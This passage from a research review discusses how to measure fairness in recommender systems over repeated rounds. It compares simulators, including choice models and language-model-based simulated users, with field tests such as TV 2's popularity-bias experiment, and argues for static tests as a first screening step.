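| System Y | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

A static test in round 1 would show a tie. The usual ways of summing up the six rounds give conflicting answers:

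| Summary | System X | System Y | Fairer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final value | 0.08 | 0.15 | X |
| Cumulative value | 1.07 | 0.75 | Y |
| Worst round | 0.30 | 0.15 | Y |
| Trend per round (slope of a fitted line) | −0.018 | +0.010 | X |
| Rounds with a gap above 0.12 | 4 | 3 | Y |

The best way to summarize fairness across rounds depends on the harm. Lost royalties add up, so the cumulative value suits them. Someone who looks for a job in round 2 gains nothing from a fair list in round 6, which is a reason to look at the worst round. For a system that will run for years, the final value and the trend matter more, although we can't tell from six rounds whether Y's gap will keep growing.

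She and her colleagues mainly use two summaries that subtract the starting gap, to separate later changes from the starting level. The average increase is the mean gap minus the first gap, which gives 0.078 for X and 0.025 for Y. The maximum increase is the largest gap minus the first, which gives 0.20 for X and 0.05 for Y. A system whose gap stays at 0.30 throughout scores zero on both, so readers need to know the starting level too.

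Averaging over runs can also hide unfairness. Suppose the gap is usually 0.10 but jumps to 0.30 in round 2 of one run and in round 4 of another. The average of the two runs never rises above 0.20, although both reached 0.30. Finding the worst round of each run before averaging avoids this problem. If women end up well ahead in half the runs and equally far behind in the other half, the average difference is also misleading, because it is zero even though no run ended fairly.

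### What the tools can model

In *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026) use SMORES, an open-source simulator that models users, providers and several competing recommenders. They list four other simulators, RecSim NG, Siren, RecoGym and RecLab, but say that only SMORES directly supports competing recommenders and users who choose between them. SMORES can therefore represent badly served people leaving, which is one of the ways unfairness builds up.

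In their experiments, a general recommender competes with one that specialises in a single genre. A user's satisfaction *s* is a running average that gives the past twice the weight of the latest list, whose value to the user is *u*:

$$s_t = \frac{2 s_{t-1} + u_t}{3}$$

After the first two rounds, users may switch if their satisfaction falls below 0.2. A user with a satisfaction of 0.3 would stay after one worthless list, which lowers it to 0.2, but could switch after a second, which lowers it to 0.13. Providers benefit according to how many clicks they get. *Fairness for niche users and providers* (2025) notes that in earlier simulations, users with niche tastes gained from a choice of algorithms, and niche providers gained even more.

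However, the niche groups can be very small. In the MovieLens version, the niche genre is romance, and only 18 of the 1,950 film studios and 329 of the 47,899 users belong to it. With so few studios, a single hit could change their average considerably.

FairSense, a tool by She and colleagues, helps researchers find which of an operator's settings, and which assumptions about how people react, affect fairness most. The researcher lists the settings and assumptions, and the tool simulates many combinations of them. Testing every combination is rarely practical. Ten yes-or-no settings have 1,024 combinations, but 12 well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of values for any two settings.

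She and her colleagues tried the tool on lending, risk scores for opioid prescriptions and predictive policing, but not on recommenders. In the policing simulation, the average unfairness between districts rose from 0.7 to 21.5 percent. One assumption, the share of crimes that police discover outside the predicted hotspots, accounted for 69 percent of the variation between combinations. In the lending simulation, the bank's choice between maximising profit and equal opportunity accounted for 77 percent of the variation.

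The same method could show whether a result about recommenders depends on an assumption such as how strongly users favour the top of the list. A rough guess is enough if the assumption hardly affects the result, but the researcher needs data on it if the effect is large. This conclusion holds only for the range of values tested, so an assumption can look harmless if that range is too narrow.

Researchers still lack a shared benchmark for dynamic fairness. Barlacchi and colleagues, who published an open-source simulator for online retail, call the evidence on the wider effects of feedback loops sparse and often contradictory. At the 2024 seminar, Joseph Konstan called for longitudinal experiments and agreed best practices. Robin Burke said there was little consensus on how to measure what providers and other non-users gain from recommendations. A useful benchmark would fix the starting data,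 the retraining schedule and a set of choice models. It would also need a record of what real users did later, so researchers could check the simulated users against it.

### Do simulated users choose like real ones?

*Recommendation System Simulations* (Chaney, 2021) discusses two weak points of simulations. One is how simulated users choose items, and the other is that people also find items outside the recommender, for example when a friend shares them.

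Ungruh and colleagues tested 14 choice models on 2,461 MovieLens users over 24 monthly rounds. They first checked how often a simulated user picked at least one film that the real user rated in the same month. With the best combination of recommender and choice model, this happened in only 4.2 percent of months. The test is very hard because the catalogue has 13,814 films and most users rate only a couple per month.

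Ungruh and colleagues also compared the mix of genres in the simulated and real histories at the end of the two years. The choice model that most often matched best, in which the chance of choosing a film falls steeply with its rank, did so for at most 26 percent of users. Giving each user their own best-fitting model helped a little. With the recommender RP3beta, for example, it raised the average similarity from 0.873 to 0.878, where 1 is a perfect match. Even this gain may be too optimistic, because they picked each user's model using the same two years of data they tested it on.

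The genre measure also seems to favour simulated users who choose very little. In the model that did best, the chance of choosing the film at rank *r* is

$$P(r) = e^{-1.4\,r}$$

If this is each film's separate chance of being chosen, a simulated user picks about 8 films in two years, while real users rated about 50. The compared histories include real ratings from before the simulation, so a simulated user who adds very few films keeps a realistic mix of genres. This might also explain why a random recommender scored 0.864 with this choice model, nearly as high as the personalised ones at 0.871 to 0.873. A good match on one measure may therefore be weak evidence that a simulation gets fairness right.

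### Does the choice model affect gender balance?

An unrealistic choice model does not necessarily invalidate a result about fairness. In a music simulation by Ferraro and colleagues, re-ranking mattered more than the choice model. The simulation used data on 78,021 listeners and 187,471 artists, 22 percent of whom were women, and compared four models of how users choose from a list of ten artists. In the first, users listen to all ten. In the second, they listen to each artist with a probability of 50 percent, which gives 5 listens per list on average. In the third, they work down from the top, listen to each artist with a probability of 50 percent, and stop after each one with a probability of 30 percent, which gives about 1.6 listens on average. The fourth adds a bias that makes users 10 percent more likely to listen to men.

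These differences had little effect on women's share of exposure over five rounds of retraining. Among the re-ranking methods, moving all men down by seven places helped women most. Moving the highest-ranked woman to the top worked better than FA\*IR, a more elaborate method. FA\*IR's target was half women, but it changed the ranking only when women's share was too low to be plausible by chance. That standard is lenient near the top of a list, because even if half of all artists were women, the first three would all be men one time in eight.

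The result is reassuring, but the four choice models are similar. In all of them, users accept artists at preset rates, whether or not the music suits them. The bias against women is also mild, and Ferraro and colleagues want to test stronger biases. They also measured fairness on the lists after re-ranking, so if a method always puts a woman first, no choice model can change her position.

Five rounds without repeated runs are also weak evidence. The results for Bayesian Personalized Ranking fluctuated without a clear trend, and Ferraro and colleagues could not tell how much of the fluctuation was a response to users and how much was noise from training. Repeating the simulation would have helped, but it required a lot of computation.

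### How errors grow

A small error in the choice model can grow large over many rounds. Suppose real listeners respond equally to two groups of artists, but the choice model makes simulated listeners 5 percent more likely to click on group A. Both groups start with 500 clicks, and each round adds 1,000. If exposure is proportional to the square of past clicks, group A gets 51 percent of the new clicks in round 1 and 62 percent in round 10. If exposure is proportional to the square root of past clicks, group A's share rises only to 52 percent by round 10. Such errors therefore do the most damage in systems that amplify small leads, where an accurate dynamic fairness test matters most.

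The best evidence on long simulations comes from *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* by Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025). They compared simulated with real listening for 1,262 people, aged 12 to 25 at the start, over 235 weekly rounds (about four and a half years). Their choice model, which comes from research on human memory, makes listeners more likely to choose genres they have heard often or recently. They adjusted the balance between frequency and recency for each person during the first six months.

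At all ages, the similarity between simulated and real genre choices still declined noticeably within months, fell fastest over roughly the first year and a half, and never recovered. For listeners who were 13 at the start, it fell from 0.68 in the first four weeks to 0.58 after a year and 0.50 by age 17, although this group had only 42 members.

The simulation went wrong because its listeners kept following their early tastes, while the real listeners' tastes changed. Alternative music, for example, fell from 17 percent of the artists the real listeners discovered at first to 13 percent by age 17. In the simulation, it stayed at about 21 percent.

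The choice model may not be the only cause of the mismatch. Simulated listeners could choose only from ten recommended artists per week, whereas real listeners also found music through friends, trends and other sources. The study also measured genres rather than fairness. If a simulation's errors are the same for two recommenders, it could still correctly show which is fairer, but that assumption is doubtful when testing a correction that changes what people listen to. Results for year four of a simulation are much less reliable than those for the first few months.

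### Language models as simulated users

Some researchers now use language models to simulate users. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi et al., 2026) presents ContextSim, a simulator that gives each simulated user a personality, a memory and a daily routine. The time, the user's mood and their budget can then affect whether they look for a restaurant or a film.

Bougie and colleagues checked their simulator, ContextSim, against 55 past A/B tests on a large food recommendation platform. They gave the simulated users only information from before each test and used them to predict how many pages people would visit. The predictions matched the real outcomes better than those from earlier simulators based on language models. The researchers then used ContextSim to choose settings for a live recommender. People viewed a 0.59 share of recommended items with these settings, compared with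 0.52 with the original settings and 0.54 with settings chosen by NDCG in an ordinary offline test.

This is much stronger validation than most simulators get, but it covers only engagement. It does not show whether ContextSim can predict a gap between groups, or what happens after many rounds of retraining. Bougie and colleagues warn that the simulated users may inherit cultural, gender and economic biases from the language model. A simulated gap between women and men could therefore reflect the model's stereotypes. They also report occasional invented judgements about rare, new or very popular items, a particular problem for research on popularity bias and new artists.

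Simulated users were also worse at recognising what people like when most of the options were unsuitable, as most items in a real catalogue are for any given user. On MovieLens, they identified 79 percent of the films their human counterparts had chosen when these made up 10 of the 20 options, but only 38 percent when they made up two.

*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) notes that simulating users accurately requires a lot of data on real behaviour, but researchers want simulated users because they lack such data. The survey adds that most of these simulators give users fixed personalities, so the users' interests do not change over time. Ungruh and colleagues found the same weakness in a much simpler simulation.

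*PsyBer-Agent* (2026) still calls current simulated users based on language models unreliable for testing a system before launch. It presents simulated users whose knowledge, satisfaction and sense of fit with their self-image change as they use the system, and reports that they match real interaction logs more closely. It also checks whether the simulated users' psychological states develop as the underlying model predicts, but this tests the software's consistency and provides no evidence about real people.

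A more relevant check for fairness would use a past field test that compared a recommender with and without a fairness correction. The researcher would simulate both versions using only data from before the test, then compare the simulated change in the gap between groups with the change measured in the test. The researcher would have to check the gap directly because a simulation could predict engagement well and still get the gap wrong.

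### Do field tests solve the problem?

Field tests don't need a choice model, but most are too short to show long-term effects. *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the longer published tests, which ran from December 2022 to March 2023 on the streaming service of the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2. Half the users got the usual film recommendations, and the other half got re-ranked lists that better matched the popularity of the films they had watched before.

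The standard settings from the research literature failed almost immediately. Researchers commonly count the top 20 percent of items as popular, but that threshold classified so many users as fans of popular films that fewer than 30 percent of the test group got a different list. The correction also mostly changed the end of the ten-film list, which many users never scrolled to. An offline test would have counted those changes as if users had seen them. Klimashevskaia and colleagues therefore counted only the top 5 percent as popular and re-ranked only the first five films.

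They then tested three versions in turn:

| Period | Correction | Click rate: usual lists | Click rate: corrected lists | Different films watched: usual lists | Different films watched: corrected lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December to 19 January | Top 5% count as popular | 24.9% | 25.2% | 2,545 | 2,884 |
| 19 January to 23 February | Top 2.5% count as popular | 18.9% | 18.1% | 2,540 | 2,954 |
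| 1 to 29 March | Less popular films added at random | 22.6% | 23.1% | 2,492 | 2,960 |

The first correction did not reduce clicks, although Klimashevskaia and colleagues had expected it to. But only the difference in March was clearly statistically significant, and that month the system chose the less popular films without considering whether they suited the user. People may have clicked on films simply because they had not seen them in their lists before. This effect could wear off, and a month is too short to find out.

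Users with corrected lists watched a wider range of films, and the difference grew from 13 to 19 percent. The correction changed each time, so the periods are not comparable and the growth does not show that the effect builds up. It is also unclear how much of the difference came from the recommendations, because in every period users with corrected lists watched more distinct films than they had been recommended (2,884 against 2,682 in the first) and must have found some elsewhere.

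The study lasted more than three months, but no version ran for longer than five weeks. Klimashevskaia and colleagues could not ensure that the same people kept using the service, which limits what the test shows about long-term changes in behaviour. They measured clicks and variety, but not whether small film studios got a fairer share of the audience.

A Spotify study comes closer to measuring long-term fairness. According to Ferraro and colleagues, Epps-Darling and colleagues found that recommending more songs by women led to a continuing increase in women's share of the music that people chose without the recommender. This supports the common assumption in simulations that listeners accept some of the recommendations of women artists in re-ranked lists and keep listening to those artists. However, the study did not track how the new listening habits affected later recommendations.

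### When test groups affect each other

Providers are often the people who might be treated unfairly, and when an A/B test splits users into two groups, the same providers appear in both groups' lists. Suppose a correction raises independent artists' share of exposure from 30 to 40 percent for half of all listeners, so that their overall share becomes 35 percent. The test doesn't measure what an artist would earn, or whether more artists would stay on the platform, if everyone got the corrected lists.

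The two versions can also share data. If the service trains one model on everyone's clicks, the extra plays from the corrected half also raise independent artists in the other half's recommendations. This shrinks the measured difference and makes the correction seem less effective than it is. It may have happened at TV 2, where the corrected lists were re-ranked versions of the ordinary recommender's output. Klimashevskaia and colleagues don't describe how the service trained that recommender.

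An operator could train a separate model for each half, but each model would have less data. The operator could also test the correction in some countries and not in others, which keeps more of the artists' audiences apart. But there are few countries to compare, and a local hit or a public holiday could distort the result. Patro and colleagues add that people reach items through search engines, price-comparison sites and social media, so events outside the platform can change exposure on it.

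Besides their cost, Bougie and colleagues note that field tests raise privacy concerns. The results may also leave the question unanswered. At the 2024 seminar, Bart Goethals pointed out that common measures such as click rates often reflect only short-term behaviour, and that the effect of recommendations can be hard to isolate because they may be just a small part of a website.

Even a long field test that kept the same groups and the same correction through several rounds of retraining would show only one of the ways the system could have developed, because a platform cannot rerun the same period. Seeing other possible outcomes requires a simulation, which can be restarted with new random seeds.

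### The case for static tests

Given these difficulties, static tests are still worth running because they take few resources, are easy to repeat, and need no assumptions about how people will respond. *Towards simulation based evaluation of recommender systems with carousel interfaces* describes tests on stored data as a complement to studies with users, and static tests can complement dynamic evaluation in the same way.

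A static test works well for rejecting systems that are already unfair. If a job site gives women much worse recommendations on the first day, they lose opportunities even if the gap closes later. Some faults are also obvious from a single set of recommendations, so more rounds would add little. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, for example, systems based on matrix factorisation left new items out of their recommendation lists entirely.

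Screening also saves much computing. Suppose an operator wants to compare 100 versions of a recommender. Simulating each for 20 rounds with 10 seeds takes 20,000 training runs. If a static test first cuts the 100 versions to five, the total falls to 1,100, with 100 runs for the static test and 1,000 for the simulations. The operator can use the freed computing for more seeds and more choice models, and run the field test only on the one or two versions that still look good.

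The threshold for rejecting a system on its static scores shouldn't be too strict, since some early gaps shrink without correction. In the music simulation by Lesota and colleagues, the share of local artists under Bayesian Personalized Ranking drifted back towards its original level. A system that passes still needs further testing. In the simulation by Holzleitner and colleagues, RP3beta covered unpopular products well at the start, then moved towards popular ones. Small differences in static scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing among systems that pass.

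Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) complain that optimisation on historical data still dominates recommender research and takes priority over understanding what the systems do. Their criticism applies to treating a better score as the goal, so it would apply equally to a simulation that researchers tuned until their own correction performed best. It applies much less to using a static test as a first check.
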